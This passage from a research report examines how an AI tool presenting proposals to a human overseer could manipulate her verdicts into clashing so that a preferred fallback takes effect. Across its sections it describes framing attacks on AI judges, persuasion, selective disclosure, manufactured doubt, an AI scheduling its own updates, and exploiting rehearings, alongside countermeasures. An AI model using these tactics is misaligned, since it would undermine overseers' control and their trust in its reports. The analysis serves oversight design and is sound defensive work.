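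Telling AI judges what will follow from their verdicts can also sway them. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models label 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe, and varied one sentence about what the scores would lead to. In the largest shift, a judge labelled 33.1% of subtly harmful responses unsafe without such a sentence, and 23.3% after reading that high scores would lead to the system's deployment. The researchers searched all 4,560 of that judge's written chains of reasoning for key phrases about the consequences and found none. Such a search can miss some mentions, but the result suggests that reading a judge's explanation may not reveal why its answers clash.

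A suggested conclusion has a larger effect. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied AI judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to check another system's work. The researchers added a false note saying that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion to the judge's. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the judge got right without it. When the two Claude judges failed, they had usually checked the work and reached the right conclusion, then deferred to the note.

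On four of the five sets of tasks, making a judge condemn good work was easier than making it approve bad work. If that holds for oversight decisions, a presenter could find it easier to make the verdict inconsistent when it prefers the fallback to an approval than when it prefers the fallback to a refusal. But a false note differs from an equivalent frame because it adds a claim about the world, which an organisation can forbid and later check.

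### People

Results from AI judges don't automatically apply to human overseers. The evidence that framing affects people is older and broader than the evidence for AI judges. Ghafouri and colleagues collected ratings that show large gaps between one person's answers to similar requests. They didn't choose their wordings to produce clashes, so their results are only weak evidence of how high a motivated presenter could push the rate of clashes.

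Some human tendencies would make it harder for a presenter to make a verdict inconsistent on purpose. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked 106 people 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants gave a probability for each answer, saw the answer of an AI that was right 75% of the time, revised their estimate, researched online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, although confidence rose less in those cases. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support for its answer.

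Confirmation bias of this kind should make an overseer's answers more alike, because her conclusion from the first description influences how she reads the second. This makes steering easier and spoiling harder. It also weakens the check, since consistent answers may only mean that she made up her mind early. The participants were non-experts working with a 2023 AI model, and Recchia and colleagues warn that the bias may be weaker for experts or under stronger oversight methods.

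AI systems are now very good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. The AI systems shifted political attitudes by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader. In the last experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus, and AI raised donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

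The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI's advantage was smaller among people who already agreed with the position or knew more about the issue.

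All of this is evidence about steering. The researchers asked each person about a policy in only one wording, so nobody knows whether the change would have carried over to others. If it did, a persuasive AI would mostly win verdicts and rarely make them inconsistent. But the fading of the effects suggests one route to inconsistency. Among participants who answered again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. An overseer who approves a proposal soon after a persuasive conversation may contradict herself when she sees it in another wording months later, because the persuasion has worn off.

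An AI may also respond to questions about its answer with more persuasion instead of a correction. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (Walsh) reports that 72 consultants checked GPT-4's recommendations on a business problem by asking it to justify them. The harder they pushed, the more intensely its replies defended the original answer, which also pressed them toward one conclusion.

### The closest tests of deliberate spoiling

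None of these studies tested a presenter that made a human overseer inconsistent in order to trigger a fallback. Hwang and Brown and their colleagues came close with AI decision-makers by deliberately choosing material that opposed the model's own answer. But the researchers chose the material themselves, and conflicting answers had no consequences.

The closest match in incentives comes from automated systems, some of which follow a fallback rule of declining to decide when their confidence is low. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) shows that an institution can exploit this rule by making its own model artificially unsure about cases it would like to avoid, without making the model less accurate elsewhere. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which covers the same work, gives the example of a dishonest lender that hides discrimination by having its model abstain on applicants from certain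 groups, which looks to the applicants like caution. These results show that a party can manufacture uncertainty to reach a fallback it prefers. However, the institution controls its model completely, and no presenter has that kind of control over a radiologist.

### Manufactured doubt

The tobacco industry is the best-documented case involving human decision-makers. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* reports that the first solid evidence that smoking damages health appeared in 1950, and that the industry began trying to discredit it almost at once. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016) explains that thousands of secret company documents leaked in 1994 and a legal settlement released millions more in 1998. The documents showed that the industry set out to create doubt by paying researchers, designing studies and founding its own organisations and journals.

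In this report's terms, the industry was the presenter, governments and the public were the overseers, and the fallback was no regulation. *Corporate practices and health* describes the strategy's reasoning that if the evidence looks ambiguous, there is no need to regulate. Cigarette companies didn't have to convince anyone that smoking was safe. They only had to keep the question open, which they could do by raising the standard of proof. *Doubt Is Their Product*, Gilbert's (2009) review of David Michaels's book on the subject, describes businesses pressing for every uncertainty to be explored before any decision, "demanding proof rather than precaution".

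Two tobacco companies used the same method after the original dispute ended, when the UK government consulted on plain cigarette packaging. They submitted a very large volume of material. According to *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation*, they judged individual studies by unrealistic standards and ignored how consistent the overall evidence was.

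Bramoullé and Orset (2015), in *Manufacturing Doubt*, built a formal model of such campaigns. Scientists believe with probability p that a product is harmful. The industry can buy m units of reassuring evidence at a fixed cost each, and citizens mistake them for independent science. Their belief q that the product is harmful is then

q = p / (p + (1 − p)·λᵐ)

where λ is greater than 1 and measures how informative one experiment is. Each unit divides the odds of harm, as citizens see them, by λ. The government follows public opinion, so a lower q means weaker regulation.

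Suppose, using invented values, that λ is 2, so that each unit halves the odds, and that the industry's best plan is to hold public belief at one in three. It needs one unit when scientists are 50% sure of harm, three when they are 80% sure and five when they are about 94% sure. Spending rises as the evidence gets stronger, until the cost exceeds what weaker regulation is worth, and then stops abruptly. Bramoullé and Orset suggest that this fits the long delays between scientific agreement and serious regulation, and the sudden reversals in some industries' official positions.

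Applying the model to oversight is an inference, but it suggests that a presenter would work hardest to create doubt when the overseer is close to a firm verdict against it, and would give up once she is sure enough. In the model, however, regulation weakens gradually as belief falls, so the industry benefits from any further reassurance. A multiple-framing check is triggered as soon as the answers clash, after which more confusion gains the presenter nothing.

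The citizens in that model are naive, but more careful people can also be misled. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models policy makers who update rationally on all the evidence they receive. An industry can still mislead them by promoting genuine, independent research that happens to favour its position. An AI presenter might likewise cause doubt using only true statements, by choosing which ones the overseer sees in each frame. The equivalence requirement is meant to prevent this, so someone has to verify that every frame contains the same facts.

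### What limits a presenter

Strong preferences are harder to change by reframing. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested two AI judges, and the larger one changed its verdict with the order of the arguments in 16.6% of pairs that people rated about equal, but in only 2.6% of pairs where people clearly preferred one. These studies give no comparable figures for human overseers, though knowledgeable people were harder to persuade, which suggests the same pattern. If the radiologist is sure that a setting is dangerous, the tool will probably fail to spoil her verdict. Spoiling should work best on close calls. A wrong outcome often does less harm in those cases, unless the options seem close only because the overseer doesn't understand them.

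If a hospital fixes the wording and prints detections and misses side by side in each template, the tool also loses its most direct way to make the answers differ, but it can still choose what to propose.

Detection is the other restraint. *Confidential Guardian* offers a test for artificial uncertainty in a model, which compares the model's stated confidence with its accuracy. A model that reports low confidence on cases it nearly always gets right is probably concealing something. An organisation can't apply that test directly to the radiologist, because human verdicts on matters of preference can't be checked against a set of correct answers.

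### Why induced and innocent inconsistency look alike

A clash looks the same in the records whether the presenter caused it, the question was hard, or the overseer was tired. Suppose that two frames clash 18% of the time through noise alone, and that a tool trying to spoil verdicts would raise this to 50%. If the hospital starts with a 5% chance that its tool is trying to spoil verdicts, Bayes' rule raises that chance to only about 13% after one clash.

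A long record helps if the tool is careless. Over 100 cases, the hospital would expect 18 clashes from noise alone and 50 if the tool spoils verdicts indiscriminately, an obvious difference. A selective tool that adds clashes in only eight cases would bring the total to about 26, roughly two standard deviations above the 18 expected from noise. A month of unusually difficult proposals could do the same. To tell the two apart, the hospital would have to know how often its radiologist contradicts herself on equally difficult cases, and the tool affects that difficulty by choosing which proposals to present.

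Asking the overseer for the reason may not settle it either, at least if she is a machine. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions on which models chose "Unknown" when that option was available. When it was removed, the models answered about 66% of these questions correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When asked why they had abstained, they attributed this to the question in 94.6–100% of cases. Their reports that a question was unanswerable were often wrong, even though nobody had tried to confuse them.

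A more promising test is to change the description and keep the case. The hospital could take a sample of clashes, have someone independent describe the options in a standard form, and show these descriptions to radiologists who haven't seen the originals. If the clashes mostly disappear, the tool's wording probably caused them, but if they persist, the choice itself is probably hard. This design is inferred from Zhang and colleagues' result, and nobody appears to have tried it on human overseers. The test can't establish purpose, because a tool that writes confusingly by accident would produce the same pattern as one that does so for gain.

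## Is doing nothing a safe fallback?

Doing nothing is a safe fallback if the organisation has decided beforehand exactly what "nothing" means, can accept the result, and stops the presenter from changing what happens when nobody acts. Otherwise, the fallback can cause a change that the overseer never approved.

Doing nothing has advantages as a fallback. If the radiologist's answers clash, the hospital keeps the present setting, and nobody has to interpret her answers or find another reviewer. The hospital also knows how the present setting performs but has only a forecast for the new one. And a presenter that wants a change has no reason to make her answers clash, because the fallback is no better for it than a refusal.

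### Bewley's inertia assumption

Decision theory has a formal version of this rule. Standard theory assumes that a person can compare any two options. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, drops that assumption for cases where people don't know the probabilities. His decision-maker has a whole set of probability distributions in mind and prefers x to y only if x has the higher expected value under every one of them:

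E_π[x] > E_π[y] for all π in the set.

Many pairs of options then have no ranking. Bewley's inertia assumption settles those cases by having the person keep the status quo unless she prefers the alternative.

Replacing probability distributions with frames, which Bewley doesn't do, gives a multiple-framing check with inaction as the fallback. A change goes ahead only if the overseer favours it in every frame.

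The rule protects her from a particular kind of exploitation. Suppose that the radiologist values three settings as follows, with invented numbers:

| Setting | Value in the "found" wording | Value in the "missed" wording |
|---|---|---|
| A (present) | 5 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

Her answers clash on the move from A to B and again on the move from B to C. A hospital that settled clashes by tossing a coin would have a one-in-four chance of making both moves and ending up at C, which she likes less than A in both wordings. In the extreme case, which economists call a money pump, someone leads a person round a cycle of such choices and takes a little money from her each time. Under inertia, the hospital never leaves A. It approves only changes that are improvements in both wordings, so no series of approved changes can leave her worse off in either, provided her values in each wording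 stay the same.

Inertia doesn't ensure that the starting point was good. If B had been the current setting, the radiologist's answers about moving to A would also have conflicted, and the hospital would have kept B. Bewley notes that two people with identical preferences may choose different options and that neither will then want to switch.

He also gives an example in which inertia preserves an earlier omission. A person borrows against an uncertain future income without considering that someone may later offer her insurance against a bad year. When the offer comes, buying looks better under some of her probabilities and worse under others, so she refuses. If she had allowed for the offer at the start, she could have borrowed slightly more and planned to buy the insurance, which would have been better under all of her probabilities. A hospital that chose its present setting before anyone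 thought of the alternative could be in the same position.

Bewley says that inertia "is not a consequence of rationality". He presents it as an additional assumption that a rational person may adopt, partly because changing her plans less often simplifies her life. His decision-maker also has no opponent who benefits from her indecision, but an overseer may have one, as governments did when the tobacco industry manufactured doubt to avoid regulation. If the hospital's own staff propose a setting that the tool is disposed to oppose, the inertia rule gives the tool a reason to cause a clash.

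In the main version of Bewley's assumption, the status quo is the plan already in force when a new option appears, which may differ from the present state of the world. If the hospital plans to install an update at midnight, the status quo is to let the update install.

### "Nothing" depends on what is already under way

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a test that separates two meanings of doing nothing. In one of their examples, you have hit a deer with your car, and it lies badly injured on the road. A friend who knows how to kill it humanely is standing by. In one version, the friend waits for your word, and you decide whether to have them kill the deer. In the other, the friend is about to kill it, and you decide whether to stop them.

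Answering "no" means not intervening in either version. But in the first version the deer goes on suffering, and in the second it dies quickly, so someone who answers "no" both times favours opposite outcomes. Lee and colleagues call this omission bias. Answering "yes" both times also favours opposite outcomes, and they call that action bias. One "yes" and one "no" is consistent, because both answers lead to the same result for the deer.

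The OMIT benchmark contains 218 such pairs. Lee and colleagues began with 680 morally ambiguous scenarios from an earlier dataset and had a language model rewrite them as pairs. They then had another model answer in the role of five kinds of moral philosopher, such as a utilitarian and a Kantian. They kept the pairs in which at least one role consistently favoured one outcome while another consistently favoured the opposite. Finally, they put the questions to eight language models without any assigned role. Four of the eight show the range of results:

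| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.550 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.450 | 0.023 | 0.528 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.110 | 0.046 | 0.844 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 0.063 | 0.227 | 0.710 |

Gemma-3-12B had the highest rate of omission bias of the eight models and Gemini-2.0-flash the lowest. But Gemini-2.0-flash also had the highest rate of action bias, and its answers clashed in 29% of pairs, compared with about 16% for Llama-3.1-70B. Lee and colleagues therefore warn against treating a low rate of omission bias as evidence that wording has little effect on a model. They also found that asking the models to reason step by step, or to state a moral principle before answering, lowered average omission bias and made more answers consistent but increased action bias.

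The rates are probably higher than an organisation would see in routine decisions, because the selection favoured hard cases. Average omission bias was about 0.30 on the selected pairs and about 0.17 on a random sample of all usable pairs. Several of the models were also small or old by 2026. The numbers are only suggestive for human overseers, because an earlier study cited by Lee and colleagues found stronger omission bias in language models than in people.

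A fallback rule of "do nothing" cannot by itself settle the clash produced by an overseer with omission bias. She has declined to intervene in both versions, and the outcome then depends on whether the friend is waiting or about to act. Similarly, if the radiologist answers "no" to both "Shall we adopt the new setting?" and "Shall we cancel the update?", the hospital gets whichever setting was already due to take effect.

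### Who sets the course already under way?

Whoever arranges the default decides what inaction will produce, and that could be the tool itself. Suppose that it has permission to schedule its own updates and that the hospital's rule is to take no action after a clash. Once the tool has scheduled the new setting, a clash is worth as much to it as approval. In the earlier example, approval was worth 10 to the tool and the average consistent verdict 3. Raising the chance of a clash from 10% to 50% then changes the tool's expected payoff by:

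- 0.4 × (0 − 3) = −1.2 if inaction keeps the present setting;
- 0.4 × (10 − 3) = +2.8 if inaction lets the new setting install.

The fallback rule is worded the same in both cases, but the tool's incentive is reversed. Omission bias would make this even easier for the tool, because an overseer who is reluctant to intervene may give conflicting verdicts without the tool encouraging them. In Romer and Rosenthal's agenda-setter model, the law at least fixed the fallback, but here the presenter can choose it.

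An organisation can remove most of this incentive by barring the presenter from starting or scheduling anything that an open question covers. It can also define the fallback as a specific outcome, such as "the setting that the radiologist last approved", instead of "no action". Someone may then have to act to produce that outcome, for instance by cancelling the update. A presenter might still misstate the default, by writing that an update is coming when it isn't, but the hospital can check that claim against its own records.

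### Three possible baselines

AI researchers met the same ambiguity when they tried to train agents that don't cause needless damage while doing a task. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues give an agent its reward for the task minus a penalty:

reward − β · d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets how heavily that distance counts. The baseline is supposed to represent a world in which the agent has disturbed nothing. Krakovna and colleagues compare three candidate baselines in simple simulated worlds, and each can lead to bad behaviour.

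One candidate is the starting state of the world. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, who eats it. Nobody can undo the eating, so an agent penalized for departures from the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt. The trained agent did this under two of the three measures of d.

Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. In this simulation, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Because the vase breaks in the world without the agent, several versions of the penalty led the agent to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

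Krakovna and colleagues call the remaining candidate stepwise inaction. It compares the outcome of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead. The agent then has no reason to put the vase back. However, a direct comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. To catch this, the researchers project what would follow from acting and from doing nothing, with the agent idle afterward in both cases, and compare the results. But they point out that this method fails for an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing there always leads to a crash, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

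A fallback rule has to produce its baseline, whereas a penalty only measures distance from it. Both can use the same candidate baselines, and an invented day at the hospital shows how these differ. In the morning, the tool finds a bleed that the staff had missed and schedules the new setting for midnight. At noon, an engineer repairs a scanner. At three o'clock, the radiologist's answers about the new setting conflict.

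| Meaning of "nothing" | Result if the hospital applies it literally | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The state of things that morning | The present setting stays, but the hospital undoes the scanner repair | It reverses other people's changes |
| The world without the tool | Staff switch the tool off and disregard the bleed it found | It throws away benefits that nobody disputes |
| The tool stops now | The new setting installs at midnight | The tool's earlier step decides the outcome |

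No hospital would apply the first two so literally, because its staff would use their judgement, but inaction was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary. A better baseline for this case is what would have happened if the tool had taken no step towards this proposal while everything else went on as it did. Under that baseline, the present setting stays, the scanner keeps its repair and the patient gets treatment. This adapts Krakovna and colleagues' idea of comparing futures, and nobody appears to have tested it as a fallback rule. It also depends on a reliable record of the tool's actions, which the tool itself shouldn't keep.

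As on the winding road, keeping the present setting is dangerous if it no longer works with the repaired scanner. The hospital then needs a substitute routine, such as having a radiologist read every scan.

### Italy's referendum quorum

Italian law has a fallback of this kind. A referendum to repeal a law is valid only if more than half of the eligible voters take part, and otherwise the law stands. On 8 and 9 June 2025, Italians voted on five such questions about job protections and citizenship. All five failed because turnout was only 30.6%, according to Gulf News' *Italian citizenship referendum and job protections fails because of low turnout*.

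The governing coalition opposed the proposals, and Euronews (2025) reported that some of its politicians urged citizens not to take part. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni went to a polling station in Rome but did not vote, according to RTÉ (2025).

Suppose, for example, that 35% of the electorate would vote for repeal and 25% against. If everyone in both groups votes, turnout is 60% and repeal wins. If the opponents stay at home, turnout is 35%, which is too low for the referendum to be valid, and the law survives. Opponents who vote "no" therefore help repeal to pass by raising turnout.

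The 2025 figures follow the same pattern. On three of the labour questions, 87% to 89% of votes were for repeal, according to italynews.online's *No quorum in referendum yet strong “Yes” vote*. Ignoring blank ballots, about 27% of the electorate voted "yes" and a little over 3% voted "no". If another 20% had turned out to vote "no", the result would have been valid, and repeal would have won by about 27% to 23%. Unless opponents could bring out more than 27% of the electorate, they did better by abstaining.

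Strategy may not have caused most of the abstention, however. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The results of the abrogative referendum on labor and citizenship* gives lack of interest in the questions and in referendums generally as the most likely main reasons, and says that politicians who wanted the vote to fail sometimes encouraged this lack of interest. It reports that only two of ten comparable referendums in thirty years reached the quorum. A quorum is meant to guarantee turnout, but it gives opponents a reason to stay at home and so could reduce turnout instead. Because all ten votes had a quorum, measuring that effect would require comparing them with similar votes held without one.

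The case also shows that people other than the presenter might want to spoil a verdict. Citizens' groups and a trade union proposed the 2025 questions, and opponents urged people to abstain. In the hospital, a supplier or a colleague who prefers the present setting would likewise benefit if the radiologist's verdicts clashed, whoever wrote the descriptions. Abstaining is lawful and open, but someone who confused the radiologist on purpose would have good reason to hide it.

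### Checking for status quo bias

An organisation may choose inaction as its fallback because the present state feels right, but that feeling can be a bias. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of the customers with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the other group's more reliable service. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but Bostrom and Ord cite this as one of many studies that point to a widespread bias towards the status quo.

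Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way to look for status quo bias. When someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad, we ask her about changing it in the opposite direction. If she rejects that too, she should explain why the present value is better than the values on either side. When a quantity can take many values, usually only a few are better than those on either side, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them.

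The hospital could use this test after a clash. The reverse of the proposed setting would miss 1 haemorrhage in every 100 instead of 3 but double the false alarms. If the radiologist rejects the reverse as well, she may still have a good reason to keep the present setting. Perhaps engineers chose it after careful trials under conditions that haven't changed, or perhaps any change would mean retraining the night staff. Bostrom and Ord accept reasons of this kind, including the burden of switching and a risk of large losses. If she has no such reason, the hospital should be less confident that the present setting should be the default.

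They also propose a double reversal test, which separates two meanings of the status quo: the present value of something, and what will happen if nobody intervenes. Suppose a fault in the scanner makes the tool raise more alarms and miss fewer bleeds, and the hospital adjusts the tool to restore its normal performance. If the fault later disappears and nobody removes the adjustment, the tool will raise fewer alarms and miss more bleeds than it originally did, just as under the proposed setting. If the radiologist would leave the adjustment in place, she has a reason to approve the proposed setting even without the fault. If she would remove it, she seems to care about the number of missed bleeds rather than simply avoiding change.

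Both tests show who owes an explanation but don't produce a verdict, and Bostrom and Ord stress that people can often supply the explanation. The simple test is also weaker for large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum. Either test requires more judgement, so the hospital gives up some of the simplicity that made inaction attractive. If the tool writes the reversed proposal, it could choose one so extreme that anyone would reject it, which would make a sensible preference for the present setting look like bias.

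How the hospital asks may matter too. When Lee and colleagues told models to imagine the default reversed before giving their final answer, average omission bias rose. They suggest that models which commit to inaction early may use the extra reasoning to justify it. The result concerns language models, but it is a reason to ask about the reversed proposal as a separate question and compare the recorded answers, rather than ask an overseer to imagine the reversal.

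### When inaction cannot be undone

Doing nothing can have irreversible effects, though people often treat it as the cautious choice because they assume they can still act later. In a simple example, the vase on the belt breaks for good if nobody moves it. Lee and colleagues describe a more realistic case, in which an adviser would let an operation go ahead if the hospital had already scheduled it but wouldn't arrange it for a patient in the same condition. For the patient already on the list, not intervening means surgery that can't be undone.

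Krakovna and colleagues' preferred measure of side effects can be used to compare these courses of action. For every state of the world, it measures how much harder that state has become to reach than it would be from the baseline, then averages these losses. Suppose a simplified hospital has three possible states: the present setting, the new setting and no tool at all. The supplier will delete the present version at midnight unless the hospital renews its licence. If the hospital renews, it can still reach all three states and scores 0. If it does nothing, it loses one of them and scores ⅓. Adopting the new setting while keeping a working copy of the old one would also score 0, so both active courses preserve more options than inaction.

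The measure treats all states as equally important unless somebody assigns weights, a limitation that Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge. It also leaves out harm in the meantime, such as a bleed that the tool misses tonight. How much an organisation should give up to keep its options open depends on the value of waiting, which is a matter for rules of postponement. But the hospital can look for deadlines like the supplier's before it asks the radiologist anything. If it let such a deadline pass after a clash, it would be making an irreversible choice based on a verdict it had just declared unreliable.

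## Is postponing the decision a safe fallback?

Postponement is a safe fallback if useful information is on its way, the presenter doesn't control that information, and the organisation can still act when it arrives. It also needs a deadline, with a default outcome set in advance. Otherwise postponement can be worse than doing nothing, because the presenter may gain from the delay or from another chance at a favourable verdict.

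Postponing a decision, unlike deciding not to act, leaves the question open, so somebody has to return to it and some setting has to run in the meantime. The hospital can wait for new facts or simply ask her again, and the case for waiting is much stronger.

### The value of waiting

The argument for waiting comes from environmental economics. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a project is worth doing whenever its expected benefits exceed its costs. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, showed that this rule can be wrong for irreversible projects, such as developing a wild valley, because going ahead gives up the chance to use what people learn later. The OECD notes that the argument holds only when uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn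 are all present.

Suppose installing the new setting deletes the old one for good, and the hospital looks two years ahead (the numbers are invented). Nobody knows yet whether the extra bleeds that the new setting misses are harmless or dangerous, and the two possibilities are equally likely. If they are harmless, the new setting is worth 10 a year more than the old one. If they are dangerous, it is worth 8 a year less when the radiologist reads the "found" wording and 14 a year less when she reads the "missed" wording. A study due at the end of the first year will show which is true.

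| Course of action | Value in the "found" wording | Value in the "missed" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Install now | 2 | −4 |
| Never install | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the study, then decide | 5 | 5 |
| Wait, but no study arrives | 1 | 0 |

If she has to choose between installing the setting now and never installing it, her answer changes with the wording. But waiting for the study beats both options under either wording, because the hospital then installs the setting only if the news is good, which gives an expected value of ½ × 10 = 5. Postponement can therefore be the only option that an overseer favours consistently. The hospital could check whether it is by including postponement among the options in every frame, although this extension of the theory to frames is an inference.

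Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, divides the value of waiting into two parts. The *quasi-option value* is what the learning is worth to someone who waits, which is 5 − 1 = 4 in the "found" wording. The *simple option value* is what the chance to install later is worth without any news, which is 1 − 0 = 1. Waiting is better when their sum exceeds the net value of installing now instead of never. Here the sum is 5 and the net value is 2, so the hospital should wait even though the project looks worthwhile today.

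This result depends on the change being irreversible. If the hospital could restore the old setting, installing the new one at once would be worth 1 + 5 = 6 over the two years in the "found" wording, which beats waiting, but −2 + 5 = 3 in the "missed" wording, which doesn't. Her answers would then clash again. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, even for irreversible choices, the prospect of learning may not favour caution when people are very reluctant to accept less now in exchange for more later.

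The argument also fails if the study doesn't arrive. In the "found" wording, waiting without the study is worth 1, which is less than installing now. If the study arrives in time with probability k, waiting is worth 5k + (1 − k) = 1 + 4k, so it beats installing now only if k is above one quarter. If the supplier withdraws its offer at the end of the first year, waiting has the same result as refusing and is worth 0 in both wordings.

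New facts may not resolve the clash. If the study finds that some of the extra missed bleeds are dangerous and others are not, the radiologist faces much the same trade-off as before, and the wording may sway her again. Before postponing, the hospital should write down which results would lead her to the same answer under both wordings. If nobody can name such a result, waiting for the study probably won't help.

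### When the presenter controls the news

A presenter that controls what the overseer learns while she waits can get most of the value of waiting. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) models an overseer who must decide when to take an irreversible step and a presenter who wants her to take it later. In one application, a drug company wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to delay a recall. The company can't hide its results, but it can choose how informative its trials are and when to run them.

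A small example, loosely based on their model, shows the effect. The hospital is considering withdrawing the scan-reading tool permanently. Withdrawal is worth 1 if the tool is unsafe and −1 if it is safe, and the hospital believes there is a 60% chance that it is unsafe. Withdrawing now therefore has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The supplier then offers a test that always passes a safe tool but catches only one in three unsafe tools.

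- The tool passes with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × ⅔ = 80%.
- After a pass, the chance that it is unsafe is 0.4 / 0.8 = 50%. The hospital is now indifferent and, as the model assumes, keeps the tool.
- After a failure, the hospital knows that the tool is unsafe and withdraws it.

The hospital's expected payoff is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, the same as with no test. The supplier's tool was about to be removed, but with the test it stays in place four times out of five. A test that caught every unsafe tool would have been worth 0.6 to the hospital. Nobody lied, and the supplier may not have known whether its tool was safe.

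Over many periods, a strongly biased presenter repeats this, releasing a little information whenever the overseer is about to act. The overseer does no better than if the presenter had told her nothing. A promise to reveal everything later would persuade her more effectively, but she has no reason to believe such a promise. If the two disagree only slightly, they agree about what to do in some circumstances, so the presenter has its own reasons to reveal everything eventually, and the overseer benefits from waiting. Even then, she may wait too long. *Persuading the Regular to Wait*, an earlier version of the paper, notes that the overseer sometimes regrets the delay afterwards.

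A presenter that wants the overseer to act sooner is in a much weaker position. Orlov and colleagues find an equilibrium in which it reveals everything immediately. If it held something back, the overseer would wait, expecting it to reveal more soon, so it would gain nothing by holding back. Its control over information can even leave it worse off than if it had no information to offer. Willingness to wait for facts therefore protects the overseer well against a presenter pushing for change, but poorly against one that benefits from delay.

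Some presenters may want action at a particular time. Chen and Liu (2026) study a person working on an uncertain project and an informed party who knows how much success would be worth and wants her to stop neither too early nor too late. The informed party does best by disclosing information at most twice, once before its preferred stopping time to encourage her to keep working and once after it to discourage her.

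These are mathematical models, and Orlov and colleagues claim only anecdotal support in the case of drug recalls. But the models suggest that the hospital should commission the study itself and fix its design and reporting date before postponing any decision. Orlov and colleagues' model also predicts that trials firms outsource will be more informative than in-house ones but will come much later.

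### Asking again

Asking the same question again is also a form of postponement, but one that may bring no new facts. Suppose that each hearing gives a verdict favourable to the presenter 20% of the time, an unfavourable one 30% of the time and an inconsistent one 50% of the time, and that the hospital rehears every inconsistent case. Write W for the presenter's chance of eventually winning. It can win at once, or reach a clash and start again with the same chance:

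W = 0.2 + 0.5W, so W = 0.2 / 0.5 = 40%.

Now suppose that the presenter can turn two-thirds of the unfavourable verdicts into inconsistent ones. Each hearing then ends favourably 20% of the time, unfavourably 10% and inconsistently 70%:

W = 0.2 + 0.7W, so W = 0.2 / 0.3 = 67%.

The presenter is no more persuasive than before and still has a 20% chance of winning any single hearing, but it loses less often, and each loss it avoids gives it another attempt. The gain depends on turning unfavourable verdicts into clashes more often than favourable ones. If the presenter also turned two-thirds of the favourable verdicts into clashes, the ratio of favourable to unfavourable firm verdicts would stay at 2 to 3, and it would still win 40% of the time overall.

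This calculation assumes that hearings are independent, so each has the same probabilities whatever happened earlier. That is doubtful when the same radiologist hears the case again, because she may remember her earlier answers, grow suspicious of a proposal that keeps coming back, or approve it to be rid of it. If she is so torn that every clash repeats, rehearing never raises the presenter's chance of winning above the 20% it had at the first hearing. Fresh reviewers make independence more plausible, but independence also makes rehearing more useful to a presenter that can spoil refusals.

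A limit on the number of hearings reduces the presenter's advantage, but leaves some cases undecided:

| Hearings allowed | Wins, no spoiling | Wins, with spoiling | Undecided, no spoiling | Undecided, with spoiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 30% | 34% | 25% | 49% |
| 3 | 35% | 44% | 12.5% | 34% |
| No limit | 40% | 67% | 0% | 0% |

A limit of three hearings cuts the gain from spoiling from 27 percentage points to 9 if undecided cases end in refusal. At the last hearing, a clash is then worth no more to the presenter than a refusal, so the presenter has no reason to cause one. If undecided cases end in approval, the limit makes things worse. Spoiling refusals then raises the presenter's total chance of getting its way over three hearings from 47.5% to 78%, which is more than it could get with no limit. The hospital therefore has to choose the limit and the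 outcome for undecided cases together.

### How United States courts treat inconsistent verdicts

Courts have long had to decide whether an inconsistent verdict should lead to another hearing. The comparison with oversight is loose, because a jury usually contradicts itself across different questions rather than different wordings of one question. But the parties have strong interests in what happens next, and court rules have had to account for those interests.

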